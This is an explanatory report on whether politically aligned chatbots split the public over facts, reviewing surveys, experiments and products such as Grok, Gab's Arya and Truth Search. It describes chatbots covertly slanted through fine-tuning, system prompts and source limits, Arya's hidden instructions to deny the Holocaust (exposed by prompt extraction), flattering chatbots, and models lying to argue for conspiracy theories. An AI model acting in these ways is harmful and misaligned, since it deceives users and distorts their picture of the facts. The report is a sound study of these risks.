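# Politically aligned chatbots, shared facts and neutrality requirements

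## What a politically aligned chatbot is and how a factual divide is measured

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce new text. A politically aligned chatbot is deliberately set up to answer from a political standpoint. The most prominent case, according to *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), is Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which its makers configured to be "not woke". A chatbot's configurer is the company, government or customer that decides how it answers.

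People disagree about whether these systems, and chatbots in general, drive the factual beliefs of the political left and right apart. They also disagree about whether law or company policy should require chatbots to be neutral, balanced, or at least transparent about their political leanings.

About half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42% of those users search for information with them, according to the Pew Research Center figures in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). Political use is less common. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a survey of 1,000 adults in March 2026, roughly 56% said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics. About 24% use them to fact-check things they have seen or heard, 23% to read up on a current issue, and 8% to collect material to win an argument. Voters told NPR that they use chatbots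 to learn about minor races with little news coverage and to check viral claims. Just before the November midterms, McQue reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. Because more than half the public never uses chatbots for political information, even a large effect on users would look modest in a national average.

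### How a chatbot gets its politics

A developer first trains a large language model on an enormous body of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it is good at predicting the next word or fragment of a word. At this stage the model only continues text, so it may follow a question with another question, because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training turns the model into an assistant. The developer trains it further on example questions with suitable answers, which is called instruction tuning, and then usually scores its answers and reinforces the ones that score well. Before releasing the chatbot, the company adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user usually never sees. Many chatbots also get a search tool.

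The text a chatbot's underlying model is first trained on already has some political tilt. Someone who wants the chatbot to have a particular politics has easier options than changing that text. They can use post-training, the system prompt, or limits on the sources the chatbot may search.

*How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) shows that post-training on a small, narrow set of examples can shift a model's politics on other topics too. The researchers assembled about 6,000 questions on six topics and had a model write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each. The right-leaning answer about the importance of addressing racial inequality, for instance, put individual responsibility and merit first. They then trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, on about 1,000 question-answer pairs from a single topic, all leaning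 the same way, and tested it on the others. Before this training, 57% of its answers on science leaned left and 5% leaned right, as judged by another model. After training on right-leaning answers about race, 6% leaned left and about 40% leaned right, although the researchers had filtered out training questions that touched on other topics. Llama-2-7B, a smaller model, took on a firm slant on two topics outside its training set after only 100 pairs. The manipulation would have been hard to spot from outside, because the training answers never named a political side. These models are old, so the exact figures are mostly of historical interest.

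A system prompt can give a chatbot a political leaning without any training. In their experiments, He and colleagues ran two chatbots on the same model, GPT 5.1, with different standing instructions. They adapted the wording from a template by Chen and colleagues that told the model to "subtly convey the principles and values typically associated with" the left or the right. In an invented example, a user asks what a higher minimum wage does. The answer might open with the pay of low-wage workers under a left-leaning prompt and with the costs to small employers under a right-leaning one, while both cite the same study. Whoever configures the chatbot, or a business that rents the model from its developer, can write such a prompt in a minute and remove it as quickly.

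Source limits control what the chatbot reads. He and colleagues restricted each chatbot's web search to outlets on one political side, using a chart from AllSides, a company that rates media bias. The left chatbot's outlets included The Guardian, MSNBC and Mother Jones, and the right chatbot's included Fox News, Breitbart and Newsmax. Such a chatbot can summarize everything it finds faithfully and still give a slanted picture, because it can't find stories that its outlets didn't cover.

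The two chatbots combined a slanted prompt with slanted sources, so the experiments cannot show which of the two mattered more. They do show that political slant and factual error are different properties. Most participants could tell which way each chatbot leaned, yet both chatbots labelled most headlines correctly. The left-leaning one was right on 88% to 91% of headlines, and the right-leaning one on 80% to 86% of true headlines and 85% to 91% of false ones. Each had to open with a verdict (true, false or unverifiable) and cite a fact-checking site where it could. Without those sites, the error rates might have been quite different.

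### Three ways a chatbot could divide its users

Deliberate political alignment is the obvious way for chatbots to divide the public, but it does so only if people of different politics end up using different chatbots. This report calls that sorting. Without it, a right-leaning chatbot that everybody used would push everybody to the right.

A chatbot can also have a default lean, which is the political tilt of its answers when nobody has asked for one. Before any tampering, all four models that Chen and colleagues tested gave mostly left-leaning answers on race, gender and the economy. A default lean in a widely used chatbot pushes all its users in the same direction. It moves them further apart only if one side believes the answers more readily than the other, or stops using the chatbot and goes elsewhere.

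A single chatbot can divide its users by tailoring, which means changing its answers to suit the politics it infers in each user. NPR followed a West Virginia man, Adam Johnson, through an hours-long discussion of his ballot with ChatGPT, in which he laid out his political beliefs. He called the chatbot "kind of a people pleaser". Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might pick out points that reinforce a user's existing lean, so that the user leaves "more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world". Neither Johnson's impression nor Batista's conjecture establishes that ChatGPT gives different users different facts. Tailoring is hard to detect because each user sees only one version of an answer.

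The distinction matters for regulation because a ban on deliberate slant would not cover an unintended default lean, and a test that asks a chatbot each question only once, from an account with no history, would not detect answers tailored to the user.

### Facts, opinions and dislike

Polarization covers several things that a chatbot might affect separately. *You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) uses the US budget deficit to distinguish two of them, policy opinions and factual beliefs. Democrats and Republicans can be expected to disagree about how urgent it is to reduce the deficit, which is a policy opinion, but the size of the deficit is a fact that anyone can look up. A third, affective polarization, is dislike of the opposing political side, which surveys often measure by asking people how warmly they feel towards each party.

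Factual beliefs, policy preferences and feelings about political opponents can change independently. Two neighbours may agree on the size of the deficit, vote for opposite parties because they disagree about what to do about it, and still get on well. An experiment in which a chatbot persuades people to favour lower taxes is therefore evidence of persuasion, but not, by itself, of a divide over facts.

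Factual divides matter because political compromise and people's policy choices depend on facts. Prior and colleagues worry that if the parties disagree even about the size of the deficit, they are further still from a compromise over what to do about it. People who are wrong about the facts may also support policies that do not serve their own values.

### Measuring the gap

Take a claim that can be checked, and ask members of two political groups, A and B, how strongly they believe it. The factual belief gap is the difference between the averages:

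G = (mean belief in group A) − (mean belief in group B)

Fragmentation is a rise in the absolute value of G after people have used a chatbot. The absolute value is used because the sign of G depends only on which group is called A.

In the following invented example, both groups rate a true claim from 1 (certainly false) to 5 (certainly true) before and after they discuss it with a chatbot.

| Invented ratings of a true claim | Before | After |
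|---|---|---|
| Group A | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Group B | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Gap (G) | 0 | 0.3 |

Both groups are now closer to the truth, by 1.2 points and 0.9 points, but a gap of 0.3 points has opened where there was none. This is fragmentation by the definition above, and also an improvement by any ordinary standard. If the chatbot had been wrong and both groups had dropped to 2.0, the gap would have stayed at zero because both groups would have agreed on the same mistake. Accuracy and the gap have to be reported separately, because accuracy alone would not show the divide in the first case and the gap alone would not show the harm in the second.

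The second experiment of He and colleagues found something like the invented case. Participants chose either the left or the right chatbot and used it to check eight headlines. Both liberals and conservatives trusted a headline more after the chatbot correctly labelled it as true, with an average rise of 1.09 points on a five-point scale. Before using the chatbots, the two groups did not differ significantly in their trust of true headlines from the news agencies Reuters and the Associated Press. Afterwards, conservatives trusted these headlines somewhat less than liberals did. The difference was small. If one liberal and one conservative rating were drawn at random, the liberal rating would be higher 17 percentage points more often than lower. This evidence is limited, because separate comparisons before and after are weaker than a direct test of whether the gap grew, and trust in a headline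 is only a rough stand-in for belief in a claim. The researchers also suspect that many conservatives distrust fact-checking sites such as Snopes, which both chatbots cited, in which case the chatbots' politics may have had little to do with the difference.

Averaging G over many claims can hide gaps, because values with opposite signs cancel. This happens when Democrats are more likely to believe a claim that embarrasses Republicans, and Republicans a claim that embarrasses Democrats. Researchers can avoid this by averaging the absolute values of G, but chance differences between small samples then count as gaps, even where the groups agree. A comparison group that uses no chatbot helps, because chance differences inflate its gap too.

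### What people say and what they believe

All of this assumes that people tell surveys what they believe, but on political questions they often don't. Prior and colleagues cite a question from 1988, the end of Ronald Reagan's presidency, about whether unemployment had improved since 1980. It had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5%. More than 80% of strong Republicans said it had improved, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. The Democrats may not have known about the improvement, or a fair number may have known, or been able to work it out, and declined to give a Republican president the credit. Political scientists use the terms "partisan cheerleading" and "expressive responding" for giving the answer that flatters one's party without necessarily believing it.

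To tell the two explanations apart, Prior and colleagues paid some survey respondents for correct answers. Their surveys, run in 2004 and 2008, each asked five questions about economic facts, such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt. A random group of respondents earned $1 per correct answer in 2004 and $2 in 2008, and time limits discouraged people from looking the answers up. The researchers measured partisan bias as the percentage of answers that erred in favour of the respondent's own party minus the percentage that erred against it. This measure differs from G but reflects the same tendency. The bias was 11.5 percentage points without payment and 6.1 with it, though the estimated drop of 5.4 points is not very precise (standard error 2.6).

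In the 2008 survey, an appeal for accuracy reduced bias about as much as payment did. A third group saw only an on-screen message stressing how important accurate answers were to the research. Bias in that group was 3.4 points, compared with 3.8 in the paid group and 9.9 in the group that received neither payment nor the appeal.

In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) paid people small amounts for correct answers and also for admitting that they did not know. The payments sharply reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans, and the researchers conclude that the apparent gulf "may be more illusory than real". Paying for "don't know" answers matters because a person with no idea of the unemployment rate may guess in their party's favour, and an ordinary survey records the guess as a belief.

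If cheerleading adds the same amount to the partisan gap before and after a conversation with a chatbot, it doesn't affect the measured change. But a conversation that makes people feel more partisan could increase cheerleading and so distort the result. Prior and colleagues found hints of such an effect when they added President Bush's name to their questions. Bias rose slightly, and incentives for accuracy became about half as effective, although the second result could be due to chance. A chatbot with an obvious political identity might also remind people of their partisanship. The chatbots that He and colleagues built marked left-leaning sources in blue and right-leaning sources in red, and participants received a flat $4 regardless of accuracy. Some of the small gap in their second experiment could therefore be cheerleading. Paying a random half of the participants for correct answers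 would be a fairly cheap way to test this.

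## The case that aligned chatbots will divide people over facts

Several writers expect chatbots to divide the public over facts more deeply than earlier media did. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta, who worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, describes "an era of parallel realities" in which each political camp has its own sources and its own chatbots that answer from them. DiResta argues that people in the "filter bubbles" of the 2010s, when search engines showed different people different results, still mostly shared the same facts. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, predicts that training conservative rivals to left-leaning chatbots will "further polarize an already siloed information ecosystem". Dennis Petri, in Christian Daily International's *The danger of trusting a chatbot with the right opinions*, warns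 against "technology tuned to our tribal biases", whether liberal or conservative.

The reasoning behind these warnings comes down to four premises:

1. People prefer sources that agree with them.
2. Companies can cheaply build and sell chatbots to suit each political side.
3. A chatbot's answers shape what its users take to be true.
4. Users seldom check those answers.

If all four hold, liberals and conservatives will pick different chatbots, get different accounts of the same events and believe them, and the gap between their factual beliefs will grow. The argument also depends on the chatbots differing in the facts they give, not only in tone or opinion. They can differ in this way even if they only leave facts out.

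### How well the premises hold up

Selective exposure is political scientists' term for people's preference for sources they agree with. According to PolitiFact, Broockman, a Berkeley political scientist, set out to test this idea on television viewers. Brookings reports that people also tend to prefer AI models that share their beliefs. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, a review by Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026), cites research in which flattering chatbots endorsed users' views almost 50% more often than other people did, and users trusted those chatbots more. But liberals and conservatives who like flattery need not choose different products, because a single chatbot that agreed with each user would satisfy both. Testing the premise that partisans will choose different chatbots therefore requires usage data.

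A slanted chatbot is cheap to build, since a system prompt is enough, and the social network Gab seems to have used one. Gilbert reports in *Gab’s Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust* that prompts designed to expose the instructions of Gab's chatbot, Arya, produced a list that included "You believe the Holocaust narrative is exaggerated" and "You are against vaccines". It is less certain whether a model will follow such instructions consistently, and Kröger and Barkett (2025) treat this as an open question in *Don't Change My View*. Answering it requires tests of the finished chatbots, and only sales or usage figures can show that people want them.

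The New York Times opinion piece *How Chatbots became Political* gives a simple version of the third premise, that people often adopt the views they meet most regularly. Direct evidence that chatbots persuade comes from experiments reported by Myers and Rosenbluth in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find*, in which a brief conversation with a trained chatbot was roughly four times as persuasive as a television advertisement. Ghosh and colleagues add that chatbots change minds largely by making many factual claims, which suggests that people's factual beliefs may change along with their opinions. Experiments that give people slanted chatbots and then measure their belief in specific claims test this better.

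Brookings cites research showing that people click on fewer web links when a search returns an AI summary. This is weak evidence that people are too trusting, because somebody who wanted to know a polling station's opening hours has no reason to click further. A more worrying habit, described by Ghosh and colleagues, is that people who catch a chatbot's mistakes in their own field may go on trusting it in fields where they can't judge the answers. Many people also use chatbots to check claims, according to Verasight's survey, and a slanted chatbot isn't much of a safeguard. To find out whether people check the political answers they get, researchers would need records of what they do afterward, including whether they look at anything from the other side.

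### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

The closest evidence from older media is a field experiment by Broockman and Kalla (2025), *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*. They used data from internet-connected televisions to find regular viewers of Fox News, the conservative cable channel, who hardly ever watched CNN, its more liberal competitor. The participants reported watching about 14 hours of Fox a week, and 92% called themselves Republicans, according to CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022).

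All 763 participants had said they would watch some CNN if paid. The researchers randomly chose about 40% of them and offered them $15 an hour to watch it in prime time from August 31 to September 25, 2020, before the presidential election. Lempinen (2022) reports in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* that these viewers watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week. To be paid, they had to pass quizzes about the programmes. Broockman and Kalla told Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, that participants answered 12.4 of 15 questions correctly on average, so most evidently did watch.

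The switch changed what they believed. Compared with the unpaid group, they were 6 percentage points more likely to think other countries had controlled the pandemic better than the United States, and 6 points less likely to think Joe Biden would end police funding, according to Yale Alumni Magazine. They were also less likely to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent mail-in ballots. Support for voting by mail, a policy opinion, rose by 7 points. Their general attitudes to policing, race and climate change stayed much the same, and the researchers found no effect on how they voted.

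Broockman and Kalla attribute these changes to "partisan coverage filtering", meaning that each channel reports the facts that help its side and skips the ones that don't. Fox told its viewers almost nothing about how much higher infection rates were in the United States than elsewhere. CNN said little about the Trump administration's success in getting Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain to normalize relations. Someone who relied on either channel could have heard nothing false about these two subjects and still ended the month with a one-sided view.

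The effects were still substantial three days after the payments stopped. Two months later, most participants had gone back to Fox, and Lempinen reports that their opinions had also reverted. But Kalla told Yale Alumni Magazine that the later data were inconclusive, though many effects appeared to have faded.

This is good support for the premise that a source shapes its users' beliefs, since the viewers' beliefs changed even though they disliked the channel before the experiment and liked it no better afterwards. Their return to Fox fits the premise about preferences. The fading of the effect suggests that one slanted conversation with a chatbot would do little lasting harm, but that daily use could keep renewing the effect. The experiment is limited as evidence for a growing divide, because it moved conservatives towards the other side's account of events and so shows only indirectly that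 their usual viewing had moved them away. It also didn't include people who would refuse to watch CNN at any price, and they might have learned less.

### What a chatbot can do that a channel can't

A television channel broadcasts the same programme to everyone, while a chatbot answers each user's own question. A chatbot user can ask at once whether mail-in ballots are safe in their county, whereas a Fox viewer had to wait for a segment on the subject. This helps a slanted chatbot give relevant answers, but it also makes it harder to filter out awkward stories. A channel can ignore such a story, but a chatbot has to give some kind of answer if a user who heard it elsewhere asks about it.

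A chatbot can also reply to objections. If a user says that a court rejected the fraud claims, a slanted chatbot can give a reason to discount the ruling, then another if the user doubts the first. People can do this too, but they are rarely available at any hour and for as long as the user likes.

The privacy of chatbot conversations may matter most. Fox and CNN are public, so Broockman and Kalla could compare a month of one with a month of the other, and each channel's critics can replay a false claim and rebut it. Usually only the user sees a chatbot's answer. In *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) define a closed-loop conversation as a sustained private exchange in which no outside person interrupts or corrects. For the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, they held conversations of up to ten prompts with ten chatbots about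 antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants, and scored each answer's risk from 1 to 5. Among the nine mainstream chatbots, the average rose from 1.6 to 2.1 over the conversation. That is still close to "low risk" on their scale, and more than half of the mainstream answers challenged the user. Researchers played the users, so the test can't show whether such conversations change anyone's beliefs.

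When a user on X tags Grok or Gab's chatbot in a post, the chatbot replies publicly, so other users can read and dispute its answer, much as they could with a television clip.

### The market for openly partisan chatbots

The openly partisan assistants on sale are mainly conservative, and their makers usually say they are correcting a bias in mainstream products. So there would be a divide even without a left-wing equivalent if many conservatives left ChatGPT while liberals stayed.

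Gab, a far-right social network, has been the most explicit about its chatbot's politics. Its founder, Andrew Torba, called on fellow Christians to join an "AI arms race" and build a "based" (slang for defiantly right-wing) AI, as Thalen reports in *‘Based AI’*. Gab AI followed in early 2024 and soon offered 91 characters, including Adolf Hitler, with Arya as the default. Torba advertises Arya as the only model that consistently tests as right-wing, according to Blue Square Alliance Against Hate's *Gab AI*. *Right-Wing Chatbots Turbocharge America’s Political and Cultural Wars* (Myers and Thompson, 2025) describes Arya and another chatbot, Enoch, as products made specifically for right-wing consumers.

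Other makers have attached chatbots to audiences they already had:

- Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, offers Truth Search, which runs on technology from the AI search company Perplexity. DiResta found that it cited almost nothing but conservative outlets such as Fox and The Epoch Times.
- TUSK, a web browser company, promises "conservative-leaning" answers in TUSK's *Gippr AI Chatbot* (2025), on the grounds that companies with left-leaning ideologies build most AI tools.
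- Mike Adams, who runs a network of more than 50 conspiracy-minded websites, has a chatbot trained on over 100,000 conspiracy articles, according to Greece Fact Check (2025). Adams promises content that is "typically censored or missing from search engines", as VICE reports.
- Glenn Beck, a conservative broadcaster, has an AI George Washington that supposedly draws on the writings of the Founders. The New Republic thought that it sounded exactly like Beck.

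Little is publicly known about how many people use these products regularly. Gab had an estimated 100,000 active users in 2022, according to Surf Wiki, a copy of Wikipedia. Its chatbot reached further by answering posts on X. Blue Square Alliance Against Hate, which monitors antisemitism, counted more than 92,000 posts that tagged the chatbot in the few weeks after July 12, 2025, and over 56,000 replies. Over 44 million posts had tagged Grok since March of that year. Tags are a poor measure of influence because people also tag a chatbot to mock it or to see what it will say.

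### Objections and replies

These numbers support a commercial objection from the columnist Hanania (2026), who argues that most people buy whatever works best and ignore its politics. Hanania says Mammoth Nation, a right-wing alternative to Amazon, attracted hardly anyone because Republicans also want fast delivery. The "Freedom Phone", which conservative influencers promoted for $500, was a rebranded Chinese phone that normally cost $119. Hanania also doubts that people want a product advertised as telling them what they want to hear.

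If 1% of conservatives used a chatbot like Arya and their belief in a true claim fell by a full point on a five-point scale, the conservative average would fall by only 0.01 points. Believers in the dividing view can reply that a small group with badly mistaken beliefs may still be dangerous, but that is an argument about extremism, not a national divide. Their stronger argument is about slant in products that people already use for other reasons. Truth Social comes with Truth Search and X comes with Grok, so their users don't have to seek out a chatbot. Hanania accepts that a company might tilt a popular chatbot slightly to please Republicans. We can learn little about that possibility from Arya's small market, because it depends on who uses Grok and its rivals and what answers they get.

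Another objection is that many partisan chatbots run on the same few general models and so give much the same answers. Truth Search came out left of centre on both political quizzes that Brookings gave it, despite its conservative sources. When DiResta asked it whether the 2020 election was stolen, it answered no, apparently because even the Fox articles it relied on reported that it wasn't. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports that even models marketed as conservative, including Grok, gave left-leaning arguments more often on average. But a shared model is little guarantee of similar answers. A study by He and colleagues produced a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot from one model by changing its instructions and sources. Truth Social seems to have changed little besides the sources, so Truth Search shows what a limited attempt at alignment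 achieves.

Hanania also argues that a model that reasons well has absorbed a large and fairly consistent body of evidence, so ordering it to deny part of that evidence tends to damage the rest. His examples are an early version of Google's Gemini, which drew Black Nazis after Google told it to add diversity to pictures, and an "anti-woke" version of Grok that began to echo Nazi accounts. Roose, in *The chat-bot culture wars are here*, likewise writes that AI systems "don't always listen" to instructions about how to behave. The US government ran into the same problem when the chatbot it launched on America.gov on September 29, 2026, promptly contradicted President Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

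By October 1 the same chatbot had stopped answering some political questions, including ones about past elections, though it still debunked other claims by Trump. The change prompted speculation that the administration had interfered. Whatever the reason, it shows that someone who can't easily get a model to deny a fact can configure it to say nothing. A maker who doesn't mind damaging the product can also have it deny facts outright. Dukić and colleagues rated 162 of Arya's 180 answers as high-risk, and validating conspiracy theories was the most common problem in high-risk answers across their study. But makers of chatbots with mass audiences are more likely to use omission and emphasis, which are harder to notice than a false statement about who won an election. The Fox News experiment suggests that these methods are enough to change what people believe.

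## The case that chatbots draw people toward the same facts

In early 2026 several writers predicted the opposite, that chatbots will bring people's beliefs about the world closer together. The journalist Dylan Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, divides media into "diverging" technologies, which expose people to more varied accounts of events, and "converging" technologies, which give the public a more shared picture. He counts the printing press and social media as diverging. His main example of a converging technology is American network television, whose three evening newscasts were on 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time in the mid-1960s. He expects chatbots to resemble network television because they "behave basically the same way for everyone" until a user gives them some context.

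Matthews starts with an incident in January 2026, when a US immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis. Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, claimed that Good had tried to run people over. When X users asked Grok, it answered that she had not. According to Matthews, the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gave similar answers. Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) points out that a single exchange proves little, since someone who looked at Grok during its pro-Hitler episode in July 2025 would have drawn a very different lesson.

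The philosopher Dan Williams predicts in "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion" (March 2026) that chatbots will be a "technocratising" force that will "shift influence back towards expert opinion" after two decades in which social media shifted it away (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). According to Hvylya's *LLMs as new intelligence bureaus*, Williams sees chatbots as a version of an old proposal by the journalist Walter Lippmann, who wanted expert bodies to assemble facts and explain them to citizens and policymakers.

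Noah Smith, an economics blogger, hopes for a "Digital Walter Cronkite", named after the CBS news anchor. In an essay republished by Asia Times, he argues that Democrats mostly discuss politics with other Democrats, whereas a chatbot's training text comes from people in both parties. Democrats and Republicans who consult a chatbot therefore both hear "something closer to the average of the country".

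Williams and Smith predict different things, because experts and the average American often disagree. What is known about the training text fits Williams's prediction better. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* lists patents, Wikipedia, The New York Times and scientific journals among the largest sources in one widely used training dataset, and says developers then train models to follow mainstream expert opinion. Chen and colleagues found that chatbots' default answers lean left, which also makes it hard to believe that they reflect the views of the average voter. On matters of fact, though, pulling people towards either expert or average opinion would narrow the gap between the parties, as long as supporters of both use the chatbots and believe them to a similar degree.

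### Why chatbots might agree and why people might listen

The few companies that can afford to train a leading model use much of the same text. The Argument adds that their researchers come from a pool of a few thousand people who move between the same firms. This overlap should lead the models to give similar answers and make similar mistakes. Grok and Perplexity indeed rarely give directly opposite verdicts when X users ask them to check the same post.

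The second part of the explanation is commercial. Vox argues that social networks earn money from attention, so a popular video about a flat Earth is worth more to them than a dull lecture on astrophysics. AI companies want to sell to law firms and banks, which have no use for a model that gets case law wrong. If the same model also answers the public's questions, the public benefits from the accuracy that businesses pay for. This is plausible for reasoning and basic facts, but a law firm is unlikely to notice or care how its model describes voter fraud. Vox also concedes that a company that failed to win business customers might instead seek consumers' attention by flattering them.

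Williams emphasizes how chatbots explain things. They can politely address one person's doubts about vaccines for as long as that person likes, while human experts are often busy or condescending. Vox adds that people can concede to a chatbot in private without losing face. Dukić and colleagues worry about this privacy because nobody is there to correct the chatbot, but on this view it makes it easier for the user to accept correction.

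### Burn-Murdoch's simulation

John Burn-Murdoch tried to estimate the effect in the Financial Times on March 28, 2026. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) reports that he drew on the Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey of Americans. A critical article by James Rosen-Birch in UnHerd (2026) describes the method. Burn-Murdoch set up language models to play members of the public, giving half of them political beliefs taken from survey data and the other half none. Each simulated user then discussed various political subjects with the main chatbots. Burn-Murdoch estimated where a real person would end up by averaging the simulated user's starting position, weighted at 80%, with the chatbot's answer, weighted at 20%.

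He concluded that chatbots "nudge people away from the most extreme positions" and towards moderate views closer to those of experts. He placed ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek on the centre-left and Grok on the centre-right.

Much of this result follows from the averaging. Let x be a user's starting position and m the chatbot's answer to that user. The estimated new position is 0.8x + 0.2m, so the gap between two users, A and B, becomes:

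G after = 0.8(x_A − x_B) + 0.2(m_A − m_B)

If the chatbot gives both users the same answer, the formula's last term is zero and the gap shrinks by 20%, whether or not the answer is true. If it repeats each user's own view, the gap doesn't change. The conversations could therefore show whether chatbots give simulated liberals and conservatives similar answers, but not that real people would converge, because the formula assumes that people move towards whatever they are told.

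The formula also assumes everybody moves by the same proportion. Suppose group A rates a true claim at 60 out of 100, group B rates it at 40, and the chatbot rates it at 90. With the 20% weight, the groups move to 66 and 50, and the gap falls from 20 points to 16. If group B distrusts the chatbot and doesn't move, the gap grows to 26, even though both groups got the same correct answer.

Rosen-Birch objects that the 20% figure has no good basis. Burn-Murdoch took it from a study in the journal *Science* of chatbots told to persuade people, which chatbots don't normally try to do when answering a question. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reports that the most persuasive AI arguments in that study tended to be the least accurate, so its results are an awkward basis for predicting that people will agree on the truth. Rosen-Birch adds that models playing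 the public may change their positions more easily than people do, because they tend towards agreement. He also describes the simulation as dealing with political stances, not beliefs about facts.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Experiments with people provide firmer evidence. In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, people who believed conspiracy theories, including the theory that the 2020 election was stolen, debated their beliefs with a chatbot. They became less convinced, and the change lasted. Many researchers had assumed that argument could do little to change such beliefs.

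*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on events only days old, when there was less evidence to argue with. The participants were Americans who suspected a conspiracy behind the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump (472 people) or the September 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk (1,042 people). Some discussed their theory with a chatbot instructed to reduce their belief in it. Others read a list of the known facts, or chatted with the bot about something unrelated. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief in the theory fell about 7 points more after the debunking conversation than after the unrelated one, and about 6 points more than after the list. Almost nothing was known about Trump's attacker at the time, so the chatbot instead urged caution, asked questions and recommended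 reliable sources. Evidence of lasting effects was mixed. Two months later, people who had had the Trump conversation were less suspicious about a second attempt on his life, but the Kirk conversation had no clear effect on beliefs about a later church shooting.

The absence of social threat may matter less than Williams and Vox suppose. Earlier variants of the experiment, which Costello and colleagues summarize, suggest that the debunking works mainly because of facts and evidence, and it still works when people think they are talking to a human expert.

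Republicans initially believed these conspiracy theories more strongly than Democrats, but the researchers found no reliable difference in how far the conversation moved each party. If belief falls by 7 points among believers in both parties, they all move closer to the truth, but the gap between them stays the same. The gap between the parties as a whole can still narrow if one party has more believers. For example, if 30% of one party and 10% of the other believe a theory, and every believer has the conversation, the party averages fall by 2.1 and 0.7 points, so the gap narrows by 1.4 points on the 100-point scale. The real figure would be lower, since few believers will seek out a chatbot instructed to argue with them.

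### The same method in reverse

A chatbot can also talk people into a conspiracy theory. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an automated fact-check rated 91% of these theories false. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory, by random assignment, and in most versions it was allowed to lie.

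| Chatbot | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

*Points on a 0–100 scale of belief.*

The truth had no consistent advantage except where the chatbot had to be accurate. Participants in the first two experiments rated the promoting chatbot's arguments as stronger and more informative than the debunking chatbot's. But debunking produced large changes of mind more often. In the first experiment, it moved 16% of participants by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for promotion.

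Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut the rise in belief by almost two thirds when it argued for conspiracy theories, and hardly affected its debunking. The share of false claims in its arguments for conspiracies fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. In about 15% of those conversations it didn't argue for the theory at all, and often ended up arguing against it. But in the first two experiments, even the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by about 11 points, because a chatbot can pick out suggestive facts and leave out their context. Broockman and Kalla found much the same with television.

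The fourth experiment also tested GPT-5.2, which mostly refused its instructions to promote the theories and usually argued against them. Belief fell by 14 points. The other three models complied in 88% to 97% of conversations. Developers can therefore build models that resist such instructions, though they don't always do so.

Two other findings are more favourable to the view that chatbots draw people toward the same facts. After the first experiment, a second conversation that corrected the chatbot's false claims lowered belief by 19 points, to below where it had started. Users of a slanted chatbot would have to get that correction from somewhere else. In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues had participants write a mock social media post about their theory. The share who would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points after debunking and rose by at most 9 points after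 promotion, an increase that could have been due to chance. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, which would slow the spread of a chatbot's falsehoods.

### A chatbot among other people

Most people also hear what their friends and colleagues think. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that included this kind of influence, with 1,265 networked participants around the 2024 US election. In each of three rounds, participants rated on a five-point scale how strongly they believed a statement about a subject such as immigration or inflation, then saw three responses and could revise their rating. All three responses came from other participants in the comparison group, while in the treatment group one came from a chatbot that tailored its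 message to the participant's likely news sources and style of argument. Finally, participants chose whom to follow.

Ratings moved towards the truth by an average of 0.35 points with the chatbot and 0.10 without it. About 70% of participants who had the chatbot followed it at least once. The chatbot group also followed people with more accurate views. Those people averaged 1.55 on a scale from 0 (fully accurate) to 4 (least accurate), compared with 2.02 in the comparison group. These averages exclude the chatbot itself.

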